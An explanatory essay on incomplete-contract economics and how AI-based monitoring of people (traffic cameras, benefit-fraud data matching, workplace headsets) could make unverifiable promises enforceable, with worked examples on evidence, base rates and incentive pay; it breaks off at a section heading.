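# How AI monitoring could make unenforceable promises enforceable

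## Why can some promises not be enforced?

A contract is a promise that a court will enforce. Actual contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things, as lawyers realised long before economists did. Early economic models assumed that the parties could write down everything that might happen between them. In the summer of 1983, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart began asking who has the right to decide about the missing parts, as Hart recounts in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). Their work led to the theory of incomplete contracts, which deals with promises that people would like to make binding and cannot. Much of this theory concerns what an outsider can find out. AI could expand this, because software can now infer a good deal about what people did from cameras, microphones and logs.

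Suppose an elderly man hires a live-in carer, who promises to be patient with him. After a month, they both know whether she has kept the promise. But if he withheld her pay because she had been impatient, and she sued, a judge would hear two opposite accounts and have little reason to prefer either.

In economics, a *state of the world* is everything relevant to an agreement that could turn out one way or another, including what the parties did. In the carer's case, it includes whether the man has a bad night and whether she snaps at him. A fact is *observable* if the parties themselves know it. It is *verifiable* if they can prove it to an outsider who can enforce the agreement, such as a court or an arbitrator. It is *contractible* if they can describe it in the agreement beforehand and verify it afterwards, so that payments or penalties can depend on it. The carer's patience is observable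 but not verifiable, so it is not contractible.

In *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design*, the legal scholars Scott and Triantis (2005) quote an example Hart gave about his own book. Anyone could read the book and judge its quality, but Hart and Oxford University Press still could not have tied his royalties to quality, because in a dispute neither side could easily have proved that the book met a standard set in advance. They tied the royalties to sales instead. People often pay for something they can prove and hope that it is correlated with what they want.

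Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not set a separate obligation for every situation in which one would be efficient, even if its terms cover every eventuality. Scott and Triantis give the example of a seller who promises to deliver a blue widget on a fixed date for $10,000. That promise applies whatever happens. But if the widget turns out to cost more to make than it is worth to the buyer, both would have done better with a clause releasing the seller.

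### Three obstacles

Promises go unenforced for different reasons, and a better sensor directly helps with only one of them.

Some promises cannot be enforced because the parties cannot describe the required conduct in advance. Hart imagines a power plant that will need pure coal from the mine next door for decades. Coal has many possible impurities, and the people drafting the contract cannot know that ash will be the one that matters in ten years. In other cases, the parties can describe the conduct but cannot prove afterwards whether it took place. Even when they can prove a breach, there may be little or no penalty. A carer may have no savings to pay damages, two governments may sign a treaty that no court has the power to enforce, or the parties may agree to drop a penalty just before it falls due.

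*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin 2002) takes a slightly different list from the economic literature: facts the enforcer cannot ascertain, facts the parties cannot foresee or describe, and facts that cost too much to write down. The list leaves out punishment, and the paper's model lets the parties set fines as high as they need, which is a large assumption in practice.

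A *monitor* is the combination of sensors, records and AI model that produces a finding about conduct. If the man's home had one, its recordings might well prove that the carer shouted. But they would not show what patience requires at four in the morning, when he has asked the same question nine times, and she would still lack the money to pay damages. The AI model might also help with description, by applying a loosely worded standard to situations that nobody thought to list. But the *adjudicator*, the person, body or program that decides whether a finding proves a breach, might not accept the model's reading.

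### The hold-up problem

Unprovable promises are costly even when nobody breaks one, because people who see trouble coming do not invest.

Suppose a supplier could retool her workshop for one particular buyer. Retooling costs 40 and makes her parts worth 60 more to that buyer, for a joint gain of 20. Once she has spent the 40, she cannot get it back, and the buyer knows this. They then bargain over the 60, and if they split it equally, she receives 30 and loses 10 overall. Because she can foresee this, she doesn't retool, and the gain of 20 is lost. Economists call this *hold-up*, in which a party underinvests because it expects the other to renegotiate and take part of the return. The supplier would need at least two thirds of the 60 to cover the cost of retooling.

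Fixing the price in advance does not solve the problem. If the buyer promises an extra 50 for the parts and nobody can prove whether the supplier retooled, she can collect the 50 without spending the 40 on retooling. This is *moral hazard*, the incentive to take less care or effort when others cannot verify one's conduct, and a buyer who foresees it will not sign.

If she can prove that she retooled, the buyer can agree to pay her 50 on proof, and they each gain 10. Any payment between 40 and 60 would work, and the amount only determines how they split the total gain of 20. But if the proof costs more than 20 to produce, they are better off without the agreement.

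Similarly, in Hart's power plant example, an owner who fears what the mine will charge later may build at a distance from it, even though hauling the coal then costs more. Because anyone can see where a plant stands, the parties can write its location into a contract, and the mine can pay the owner up front to build next door. A requirement to install a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently may be much harder to put in a contract. The theory needs some investments that are hard to contract on, because without them there would be no hold-up to explain. Those are the investments for which better monitoring would matter.

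### What people do instead

The classic substitute for a complete contract is ownership. In Grossman and Hart's 1986 model and Hart and John Moore's 1990 model, an asset's owner holds the *residual control rights*, the right to decide how to use the asset in any situation the contract doesn't cover. If the power plant's owner buys the mine, the hold-up over ash disappears, because the owner can order the mine's manager to dig low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. But the purchase also gives a manager who owned her mine less reason to look for improvements. As an owner, she could carry out her own ideas for running it and keep the proceeds. As an employee, she needs permission, and her boss can demand a share of the gains for granting it. Which party should own the mine therefore depends on whose investment matters more.

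Who owns the machinery also affects whether the supplier invests. Suppose the machinery, once retooled, could earn 30 from other customers. If the supplier owns it, she can earn that 30 without the buyer, so the two bargain only over the other 30. She gets half of that, which brings her total to 45 and covers her cost of 40. If the buyer owns the machinery, the supplier has no such alternative, so she would get only 30 and does not invest.

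Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used the same reasoning on private prisons in 1997. Prison contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, but the three economists argued that the contracts leave serious gaps over guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A private operator can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, while a government that runs the prison itself can forbid this. This suggests that part of the case for public ownership would weaken if outsiders could verify the use of force. Economists have tested a prediction of this kind in trucking.

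Lenders and investors rely on control in a similar way. A lender may be unable to prove that a manager ran the business badly, but it can easily prove that a payment was missed, and a debt contract gives the lender control when that happens. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that venture capital contracts often shift votes or board seats to the investor when a verifiable measure, such as earnings, falls below a preset level.

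Repeated dealing works without any outsider. In a *relational contract* the parties keep an informal agreement because both value the future of the relationship, so it is enough that each can observe what the other did. Go back to the supplier, and suppose she faces the same decision every year. The buyer promises her 50 each time, with no court to back the promise. Once she has retooled, the buyer could bargain her down to 30 and save 20. But she would never retool for that buyer again, and the buyer would lose a profit of 10 in every later year. If δ is what one unit of money next year is worth to the buyer today, keeping the promise pays when

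10δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 20,

which means when δ is at least two thirds. A buyer who is short of cash, or who expects to close down next year, fails that test. So does one who can easily find another supplier who hasn't heard about it. Outside enforcement can also upset such arrangements, by making the end of the relationship less costly to the party who cheats.

Vague terms are the substitute that lawyers know best. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, searched 24,965 contracts and found "best efforts" in about 17 percent and "reasonable" in about 53 percent. Economists had tended to assume that parties would avoid phrases such as "best efforts" because no court could verify them. Scott and Triantis argue that vague terms let the parties put off work, since people drafting a precise contract have to think through everything that might happen, whereas a judge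 has to consider only what did. The parties can also guide the judge by adding examples. If a restaurant franchisee promises best efforts to protect the trademark, including keeping the premises clean, a court will look for similar failings. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, in *Contractibility Design*, show in a model that even small costs of foreseeing contingencies and writing terms lead to contracts that distinguish only a limited number of cases.

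### Could reporting games replace proof?

If both parties know the truth, perhaps a contract could make them tell it without anyone needing evidence. Scott and Triantis describe a crude version. A contract sets a price of $100 if demand is low and $200 if it is high, and only the parties know which it is. Each reports the level of demand to the court. If the reports match, the trade goes ahead at the corresponding price; if they differ, both parties go to jail. Each party therefore wants to match the other's report, whether or not it is true, so two matching lies would also pass.

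Economists have designed games without that flaw, and Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, used them to object to the whole theory of incomplete contracts. The theory's models assume that people cannot describe the future in physical terms but can forecast what it will be worth to them. Without that forecast, people would not foresee hold-up, so they would have no reason to hold back their investments. Maskin and Tirole argued that people who can forecast their payoffs could write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them, with a game to keep everyone honest. Under fairly general conditions, they would do as well as if they had been able to describe everything at the start.

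Hart works through a game of this type for the coal mine. The mine's manager is paid more if she reports a higher cost, so she is tempted to inflate it. If her true cost is 10 and she reports 16, the power plant's owner, who knows the truth, can challenge her and name 10 as the real figure. She then pays a large fine to a third party and has to choose whether to supply coal at 13, halfway between the two figures. She makes 3 by supplying, so she supplies, which exposes the lie, and the fine goes to the plant's owner. If her cost had really been 16, she would have lost 3 by supplying, so she would have refused, and the owner would have had to pay the third party a fine for a false challenge. If both of them reason this through, she reports 10 to begin with and nobody pays a fine.

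Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published, Hart knew of no contract that used such a game. Several explanations have been proposed, and more than one could be true.

Renegotiation is one problem with games that use fines to enforce a promise. The fines have to go to an outsider, because a party that stood to receive a fine would have a reason to provoke it. But when a fine is due, both parties would rather split the money between themselves. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) answered Maskin and Tirole with a model in which contracts really are incomplete, a result that depends on the parties being unable to rule out renegotiation. Maskin's reply is that people who dislike risk could replace the fine with a gamble. The loser of a challenge would pay or receive a large sum on the toss of a coin. This would deter the loser without enriching the other party on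 average, so the other party would have less to gain by provoking it. The idea is ingenious, but it is hard to picture two firms signing such a contract. Hart himself was not comfortable with the assumptions needed to show that these games fail, which include that the parties are indifferent to risk and have no third party to use.

Another explanation is that judges do not jail people for mismatched reports and generally will not enforce a clause that bars the parties from changing their contract. Hart thinks this only raises the question of why they don't, since plenty of smart judges could have learned to enforce such games if the games were useful.

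Laboratory evidence suggests that these games fail because of how people play them. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which one such game failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) finds that large fines make people retaliate against a partner who has legitimately challenged them. It also presents a new game that takes this retaliation into account and achieved high rates of truth-telling. Hart concludes that people are not fully rational in the way the games require. In later work with Moore, he assumed that a party who feels badly treated will quietly do a worse job while keeping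 to the letter of the contract.

Maskin and Tirole also point out a limit that bears most directly on monitoring. They imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he worked and red if he shirked. Nobody cares about the colour. The parties can write a contract that pays for blue widgets if they foresee this, but otherwise no game will reliably draw the information out afterwards. These games work by offering choices whose appeal depends on the truth, and the colour doesn't change the appeal of any choice. A carer's patience last Tuesday is much like the colour, because it may not affect what she or the man she cares for would accept today. The games work on facts that still affect what people want, such as a cost or a value, so there may be no substitute for evidence when the conduct is already past.

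### How much proof is enough?

In a civil case, the court compares two self-interested accounts and asks which is more likely. Scott and Triantis think contract theorists go wrong by picturing the court instead as an investigator that must find the truth. The side telling the truth can usually produce evidence more cheaply, and the parties can change the odds through their contract, for instance by agreeing who carries the burden of proof. Verifiability, treated so far as a yes-or-no matter, then becomes a question of how much a given degree of proof costs and whether the better incentives are worth it.

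In their example, an agent would invest $30 in a venture if left to herself, but her contract requires $60 and sets a fixed sum in damages if she falls short. The court has only imperfect evidence of how much she invested. The damages clause still gives her some reason to comply if the court is more likely to find a breach when she has committed one than when she has not.

An agent's incentive to keep her promise depends on how much more likely a court is to find a breach if she shirks than if she complies. Suppose that shirking leaves her $20 better off, and that the court would find a breach 70 percent of the time if she shirked and 30 percent of the time if she complied. Shirking then raises her chance of paying damages by 40 percentage points, so damages of just over $50 are enough to deter it. If the evidence is worse and the chances are 55 and 45 percent, damages must exceed $200. An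 agent who complies would then expect to pay about $90 for breaches she never committed, compared with $15 before, and would want a higher fee to compensate. Unreliable evidence can also lead an agent to do too much. If damages grow with the shortfall, she may invest $61 instead of $60 to be safe, even though the extra dollar adds less than a dollar to the venture's value.

By this reasoning, a useful monitor has to widen the gap between those two percentages and cost less than the promise is worth, but it can still leave some doubt about what the carer did. If the gap stays narrow, the damages needed to make the promise binding may be more than the carer could ever pay.

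## Which facts can AI turn into evidence?

For a monitor to help the elderly man prove that his carer was impatient, five steps have to succeed. A sensor has to pick up what happened, a record has to preserve it, and a model has to interpret the record. Then someone has to show that nobody altered the record, and an adjudicator has to compare the finding with what the parties agreed. AI has greatly improved the interpretation of records. It has done less for the other steps, and has made it harder to show that a record wasn't altered.

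### From event to proof

The Australian state of Queensland uses this kind of process to enforce traffic law. Roadside cameras photograph passing cars, an image-recognition system picks out pictures that may show a phone or seatbelt offence, and people check those pictures before the state fines anyone. *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (Queensland Audit Office, 2025) describes the programme. A haulage firm would need the same kind of evidence to enforce a contract in which its drivers promised not to use their phones while driving.

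AI can produce evidence only about facts that sensors or records capture. Queensland's cameras covered 12 fixed lanes and whatever nine portable devices could reach, so they produced no evidence about drivers texting elsewhere. In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used travel data to look for people who had moved abroad while claiming Child Benefit, which is for families living in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the data covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. HMRC was matching data, not using AI, but an AI model couldn't have found a ferry crossing in a list of flights either. AI does make more sensors worth installing, because it can review footage that nobody has time to watch.

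Even a complete record may not record the fact that matters. The travel data showed who intended to fly, so a parent who fell ill and cancelled at the last minute could be counted as having left the country.

The model is used to derive a finding from the record, and it helps mostly by increasing the number of records that can be checked. A person could always spot a phone in one photograph, but nobody could look through 200 million of them.

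The next step is attestation, which means showing that a record is authentic. If the man's family holds the recordings, the carer has good reason to wonder what they cut, and AI has made convincing fakes easy to make. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs, digital signatures and hardware attestations as technical remedies. A signature made inside a camera can show that a file hasn't changed since it was recorded. It can't show that the scene was genuine or that the camera recorded the whole argument. Likewise, a passenger list that wrongly includes the parent who stayed at home would still be wrong if it were signed.

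Finally, someone has to judge the finding against the terms of the promise. In Queensland, an employee of the camera contractor checks each flagged picture, two people at the state revenue office review those that remain, and the driver can contest the fine in court. These reviewers have a simple question to answer, but judging whether a carer's sigh amounts to impatience is much harder.

If each of the five steps has a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five hold about 77 percent of the time. Making the model perfect would raise this only to 81 percent.

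### How far AI moves different facts

AI has gone furthest in turning physical acts in front of a sensor into evidence. In 2024, Queensland's system made 208.4 million assessments, sometimes checking one photograph for both offences. It passed 2.7 million to the contractor's staff, which cut human checking by 98.7 percent. The staff sent 137,000 to the revenue office, which issued 114,000 fines, some of which it later withdrew. The transport department audits the system's results against human judgements every week, but these totals don't show how many offences the system missed.

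Computers can also find facts in sets of records too large for people to check. Some 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, too many for officials to compare with flight records by hand, so HMRC used computer matching to pick out claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. Of the 23,794 families HMRC investigated in the first rollout, 38 percent turned out to be ineligible, 59 percent were either eligible or cleared by a check of payroll records, and the rest were undecided. The computer could easily find people with no return flight, but inferring from this that they lived abroad was unreliable. Language models could search emails, invoices and a carer's daily notes in a similar way, but each time someone would still need to test whether the record showed a breach.

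How easily the quality of text and speech can be verified depends heavily on who is checking. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, call a task verifiable if a non-expert can judge the result. They class customer service and routine writing as easy to verify, and financial modelling and mathematical proofs as hard. Catalini and colleagues use mathematical proofs as an example of easy verification. Both can be right, because a manager with no training cannot judge a proof written in prose, but a program can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted. Few promises about quality come with anything like a proof checker. Wu and Sundararajan's classification also draws on studies of how much AI helps workers, not how well an AI model grades their work.

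#### Burger King's headset

Fast-food employers have only recently begun to record workers' speech. Durbin (2026) reports in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the chain was testing a voice assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants. Patty answers questions about recipes and warns managers when the drinks machine is running low. It can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. It starts listening when a customer pulls up to order and stops when the car drives away, according to NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers*.

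Employers have always expected employees to be polite, but until now a manager had to be within earshot to know whether they were. With a headset and a transcript, an employer could write "says thank you to every customer" into a contract and check it. The employer couldn't do the same with "is friendly", because a worker can say thank you with contempt, and a kind one may forget to say it while helping a customer find a dropped card. Requiring the words in place of friendliness is the same compromise Hart and his publisher made over his royalties, and it creates the same problem, since a worker can easily say the words without being friendly.

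Accounts differ on whether Patty scores individual employees. Burger King told Durbin that the project was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts", while Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes Patty as rating employees. Managers can ask how their restaurant is scoring on friendliness, according to HRD's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*. The distinction matters for enforcement because a restaurant's average can't prove that any particular person broke a promise. Durbin gives no error rate for the word tracking, which has to pick up hurried speech over the noise of a fryer.

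#### Effort, feelings and causes

Effort and care are harder to turn into evidence, because sensors usually measure only something correlated with them. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), drawing on an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main, reports that Domino's, Papa Johns and Burger King are using or testing systems that track measures such as delivery drivers' speed and the time employees take over routine tasks. Some of these systems produce individual scores that can affect shifts and discipline. Workers object that the technology can overlook real circumstances. An order may be slow because the cook was idle or because the last customer changed his mind twice, and the time alone doesn't show which. Neither article reports how often the scores match a worker's actual effort.

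AI can also destroy evidence of effort. Employers have traditionally inferred effort from results, and this works only if effort makes a visible difference to them. In Wu and Sundararajan's model, a worker gets a bonus for a good result, and the smallest bonus that makes her work hard is

c / (p₁ − p₀),

where c is what the effort costs her, p₁ is the chance of a good result if she works hard, and p₀ is the chance if she leaves the job to an AI system. Suppose effort costs her 10, and the chances are 80 and 30 percent. A bonus of 20 is enough. Now suppose better AI raises them to 85 and 60 percent. The results are better, but the bonus has to rise to 40, because a good result now reveals much less about whether she did anything. Her expected pay, net of effort, goes from 6 to 24. Economists call this surplus a *rent*, meaning pay above what is needed to compensate a person for the effort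 or cost of doing the job. A long, careful report used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had spent a week on it.

The evidence is weakest for intentions and emotions. HMRC's investigation could establish that a family was ineligible, but the travel record is the same whether the family hid a move or forgot to report it. Burger King says it is working on ways to capture the tone of conversations as well as the words, according to HRD. Tone is closer to friendliness than words are, but developers need to know the right answer to measure a system's accuracy, and outsiders often can't check what someone feels. Developers can ask people to label recordings and then test whether a model agrees, but a high score would show only that the model matches the labellers' judgments, not what the speaker felt. A patient carer with a flat voice could fail every day. The European Union has also banned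 most emotion inference at work.

Causation is also difficult to establish because no sensor can record what would have happened otherwise. If the man falls and breaks his hip, a camera may show that the carer had left the room, but not whether he would have fallen with her there. HMRC faced a similar problem when the share of investigated matches that were ineligible fell from 54 percent in its 2024 pilot to 38 percent in the rollout. HMRC attributed the drop to letting families confirm their eligibility by telephone, but it had also moved the payroll check and extended the search from one year of travel to five. Although HMRC had a file on every family, the National Audit Office found the two stages hard to compare. AI can help to estimate causes when there are many similar cases to compare, preferably with some random variation between them, but a single fall provides neither.

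### Why accuracy is not proof

Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 2 percent of the cases in which nobody did anything wrong. This sounds like a monitor a court could rely on. Suppose also that 2 percent of cases are breaches, and take 10,000 cases:

| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 200 | 190 |
| No breach | 9,800 | 196 |
| Total | 10,000 | 386 |

Only 190 of the 386 flagged cases, about 49 percent, are breaches. Innocent cases are so much more common than breaches that the 2 percent wrongly flagged outnumber the breaches caught, even though nearly all breaches are caught.

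On its own, a flag falls just short of the civil standard of more likely than not, and far short of the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to put a number on the criminal standard, but people commonly interpret it as 90 or 95 percent certainty. To reach 95 percent with a single flag, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms from 2 percent of innocent cases to about 0.1 percent.

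Queensland's figures show that when breaches are rare, most flags can be false even if the monitor seldom makes mistakes. If every fine marks a real offence and the reviewers rejected no real ones, the system wrongly flagged only about 1.2 percent of assessments where there was no offence. Yet only about 4 percent of the pictures it flagged led to a fine. This is tolerable because the state uses a flag only to prompt a human review, which takes seconds per photograph. If a monitor deducted pay automatically on the same evidence, about 24 out of 25 deductions would be wrong.

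The share of flags that are correct also depends on how people behave. If the monitor deters three quarters of breaches, cutting them from 2 percent of cases to 0.5 percent, only 19 percent of its flags will be correct, although the monitor has not changed. If the parties switch it on only after a complaint, and a fifth of complaints are justified, 92 percent of its flags will be correct.

The monitor is still an excellent deterrent, because a breach makes a flag 93 percentage points more likely. Damages of about $21.50 per flag are enough to deter an agent who would gain $20 by shirking, and an agent who always complies would expect to lose only 43 cents. Two firms might happily accept those terms, even though half of the penalties would fall on someone who did nothing wrong. That error rate is harder to accept when a flag means that a carer loses her job.

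#### A second signal

Often the easiest way to make a flag more convincing is to add another source of evidence. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. It would confirm about 180 of the 190 real breaches the first monitor flagged, but only about 4 of the 196 false alarms, so 98 percent of the cases flagged by both would be breaches. But requiring both flags would catch only 90 percent of all breaches, compared with 95 percent for one monitor.

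Most of that improvement depends on the two monitors' false alarms being independent, so a second microphone in the same kitchen may add little. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because an argument on television sets off both, only 65 percent of the cases flagged by both are breaches.

HMRC also had payroll records, which were roughly the right kind of second signal. Someone who appears to be abroad but is still on a British employer's payroll probably hasn't moved, and missing ferry data doesn't cause payroll errors. In the pilot, staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone. This removed 527 of 4,183 matches and raised the ineligible share from 54 percent to 61 percent. For the rollout, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process and stopped each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. About 14,000 of these families later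 proved eligible or passed the payroll check. HMRC brought back a simplified version of the check that autumn. The check removed 5,327 cases, and the ineligible share of the rest was about 49 percent instead of 38.

The gain was modest because payroll records can clear only people with an employer. A parent at home with a baby does not appear in them. The percentages also depend on what HMRC accepted as proof of residence, and the National Audit Office thinks telephone confirmation probably lowered the standard of proof. In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC checks payroll records first and gives families at least a month to reply before stopping any money.

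### Is checking falling behind?

So far AI has been helping the person who checks. Catalini and colleagues argue that it helps the person, or machine, doing the work a good deal more. For each task they compare two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long the truth takes to come out, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, whereas an investment in a start-up may take years to prove itself, and whoever vouched for it is on the hook all that time. Experience makes checking faster, but if experts' pay rises faster than their experience, the best of them cost more per check.

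The paper defines the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It predicts that the gap will widen because AI takes over the routine work that would have trained beginners to become checkers, and experts who correct AI's output produce data used to train AI to replace them. Firms then deploy unverified work because it is cheap and others bear much of the risk.

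Whether the verifiable part of the economy would shrink depends on whether one measures the share of AI's work that people can check or the number of tasks. Suppose AI can do 40 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 30 of those. Later it can do 80, and people can afford to check 40. The checkable share has dropped from 75 percent to 50, but the number of checkable tasks has gone up. In the formal model, more computing power alone can never reduce the number of tasks that are both automated and checkable. That number can fall only if checking becomes more expensive, for instance because expertise decays. Someone who wants to make one more promise enforceable should care about the number of checkable tasks, not the share.

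The paper presents a theoretical model and does not measure the gap, but HMRC's rollout fits the model closely. Matching records let HMRC flag suspected cases with very little effort, but experienced staff to check them were scarce. HMRC could not get the compliance officers it had planned on, so it used temporary workers. It thought the payroll check was too complicated for them and stopped doing it as a first step. HMRC had projected a return of £14 for every £1 spent, so money was hardly the obstacle, but families bore most of the harm from mistakes. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants.

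Queensland is the opposite case. AI sharply cut the cost of checking whether drivers were using phones, but it didn't make driving or phone use at the wheel any cheaper, so the amount of conduct to check stayed roughly the same. This should hold for many promises about what people physically do. People still add to the cost, since the contractor's staff looked at about 24 pictures for every fine, but they can judge each picture almost at once. In the model's terms, t is close to zero.

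The argument is more worrying for promises about work that AI can produce, such as reports, code or a carer's written notes. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI could check such work cheaply, but warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the producer creates false confidence, which is the same problem as with the two microphones. A driver's reasons for picking up a phone don't affect a model that looks for phones in photographs. But if a carer has a chatbot write up her day and the agency uses the same chatbot to review her notes, it may approve a fluent account of how patient she was even if she wasn't.

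## When does better evidence make a better contract?

A monitor's findings can be accurate enough for both parties to accept and still be useless as a basis for payment. Suppose an insurer wants its customers to lock their doors. Locking up makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes once inside. A burglary is therefore evidence about whether the customer locked the door, and the value of the stolen goods adds nothing to that evidence. The insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and pay the rest of the loss in full, even if it can value the stolen goods exactly. The economist Bengt Holmström uses a break-in of this kind as an example in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016).

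### What a signal has to add

The general rule comes from Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. Economists now call it the *informativeness principle*: a new signal is worth putting in a contract if, and only if, it adds information about conduct to what the existing measures already reveal. Let e be a worker's effort, x the result that her pay already depends on, and y the new signal. The new signal is worthless if

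f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x),

where f, g and h are probabilities. The condition means that once the parties know x, the chance of seeing any particular y is the same whether or not she made an effort. If the condition fails, some contract that uses y leaves both parties better off than the best contract without it.

A signal can pass this test without measuring the worker at all. Holmström imagines a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also fail because of a component he can't control. If the owner can find out which component failed, she can pay him more when the failure wasn't his fault, which makes it cheaper to motivate him. Similarly, a bedroom sensor that shows the elderly man woke nine times in the night helps in judging how his carer spoke to him at breakfast, even though it reveals nothing about her directly.

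Any informative signal has some value if it is free, even if it is very noisy and the worker dislikes risk, as Holmström assumed. This is because the parties can tie a very small amount of money to the signal, and as that amount shrinks, the risk it adds shrinks faster than the incentive it provides. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) reports that economists believe this to be the most robust result in the literature on moral hazard. But somebody deciding whether to buy a monitor also needs to know how much its signal is worth, and Holmström pointed out that the result doesn't show this.

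### What a better signal is worth

Suppose a worker has no savings, so her employer can pay her a bonus but can't fine her. Economists call this restriction *limited liability*. She doesn't mind risk, and effort costs her 10. The employer can't see her effort, only a signal that is either good or bad. As before, the smallest bonus that makes effort worthwhile is the cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the chance of a good signal.

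| | Old signal | AI signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "good" with effort | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of "good" without effort | 50% | 5% |
| Smallest bonus | 100 | 11.1 |
| Expected pay | 60 | 10.6 |
| Worker's rent | 50 | 0.6 |

Suppose the job is worth 40 to the employer. With the old signal, she would have to pay 60 on average to get it done, so she doesn't offer it. With the AI signal, she pays 10.6 and gains 29.4. Better evidence has created a job, although the employer gets nearly all of the benefit.

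Now suppose the job is worth 100, so it would exist even without the better signal. The signal raises the employer's profit from 40 to 89.4 and cuts the worker's rent from 50 to 0.6. Their combined gain is 90 either way, so the signal only moves money from the worker to the employer. The employer would still pay up to 49.4 for it. If the monitor cost 45, the employer would buy it and gain 4.4, the worker would lose 49.4, and together they would be 45 worse off. Employers' willingness to pay for monitoring is therefore a poor guide to whether it makes anything new possible. A worker with some bargaining power would keep more of the rent, but the employer would still have a reason to spend money to capture it.

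The worker's rent is

c × p₀ / (p₁ − p₀),

where c is the cost of effort, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a good reading with and without it. The rent comes from the chance that somebody who does nothing gets the bonus anyway. Suppose another monitor never credits an idle worker but recognises real effort only 30 percent of the time. The bonus would have to be 33.3, expected pay would be exactly 10, and the rent would disappear. For this purpose, the monitor that misses most of her effort beats the one that is right 95 percent of the time, as long as she really is indifferent to risk.

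#### Why it matters that she cannot pay

If the worker had savings, the old signal would have been good enough. The employer could charge her 50 for the job and pay her 100 after a good reading. On average she would receive 10, which just covers her effort, and the job worth 40 would be worth offering. But 40 percent of the time she would work hard and still lose 50. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk, a result that depends on the agent being able to bear losses. So better evidence should matter most in agreements with people who have little money or who dislike risk, such as employees and small suppliers. It should matter less with a large construction firm, which can post a bond.

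The AI signal is better in every job of this kind, not just this one, and the test is whether each signal can reproduce the other's contract without fines. With the AI signal, the employer could pay 60.6 after a good reading and 49.4 after a bad one, so the worker would expect 60 if she worked and 50 if she didn't, exactly as under the old contract. The employer could then cut both payments by 49.4 without changing the incentive. To copy this new contract with the old signal, the employer would have to fine the worker 49.4 after a bad reading, which isn't possible. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, proves that, with limited liability and no aversion to risk, one measure is always at least as cheap as another if and only if it can reproduce, without fines, every incentive that the other can create without fines. For many pairs of measures, neither can do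 this, and the better one depends on the job.

By the informativeness principle, the employer should keep using the old signal once she has the AI one. If their errors are independent, she can pay 18.3 only when both signals are "good", which lowers expected pay from 10.56 to 10.46. That saves her only 0.1, so she should drop the old signal if collecting it costs more than that. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) studies the same problem with a continuous measure of performance, where the best contract resembles a stock option. Less noise makes the option worth less to the worker, so the worker's rent falls here too, and the employer has to weigh that saving against the cost of precision.

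The example assumes that the signal covers the whole job. If it covers only part, the bonus can draw effort away from the rest.

### Why cheap proof can leave a contract vague

So far we have considered only whether the worker made an effort, but most promises are a matter of degree. *Contractibility Design*, by Corrao and colleagues, is about how finely a contract should distinguish those degrees. In its main application, a buyer hires a contractor who can put in any level of effort from 0 to 1. Contractors differ in productivity, and the buyer can't tell how productive hers is, so she offers a menu of effort levels with a payment for each.

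The promises the buyer can enforce depend on the *evidence structure*, meaning the evidence that each level of effort could produce. If a contractor promises an effort of 0.8 and delivers 0.5, she can prove a breach only if 0.5 can produce some piece of evidence that 0.8 never could. Otherwise the arbitrator treats him as having complied. A proven breach brings a fine as large as necessary, and this contractor, unlike the worker with no savings, can pay it.

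*Front-end costs* are the costs of foreseeing contingencies and writing terms before anything happens. The buyer pays them for every pair of levels that her evidence can tell apart, including pairs that never matter. *Back-end costs* are the costs of producing evidence and proving a breach afterwards. She pays them only for distinguishing the level the contractor actually chose from others.

Even small front-end costs limit the best contract to a finite number of effort levels. If there are only back-end costs, the best contract recognises infinitely many levels, unless those costs are so large that the buyer no longer wants anything between the two extremes of effort.

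#### Why one more distinction stops being worthwhile

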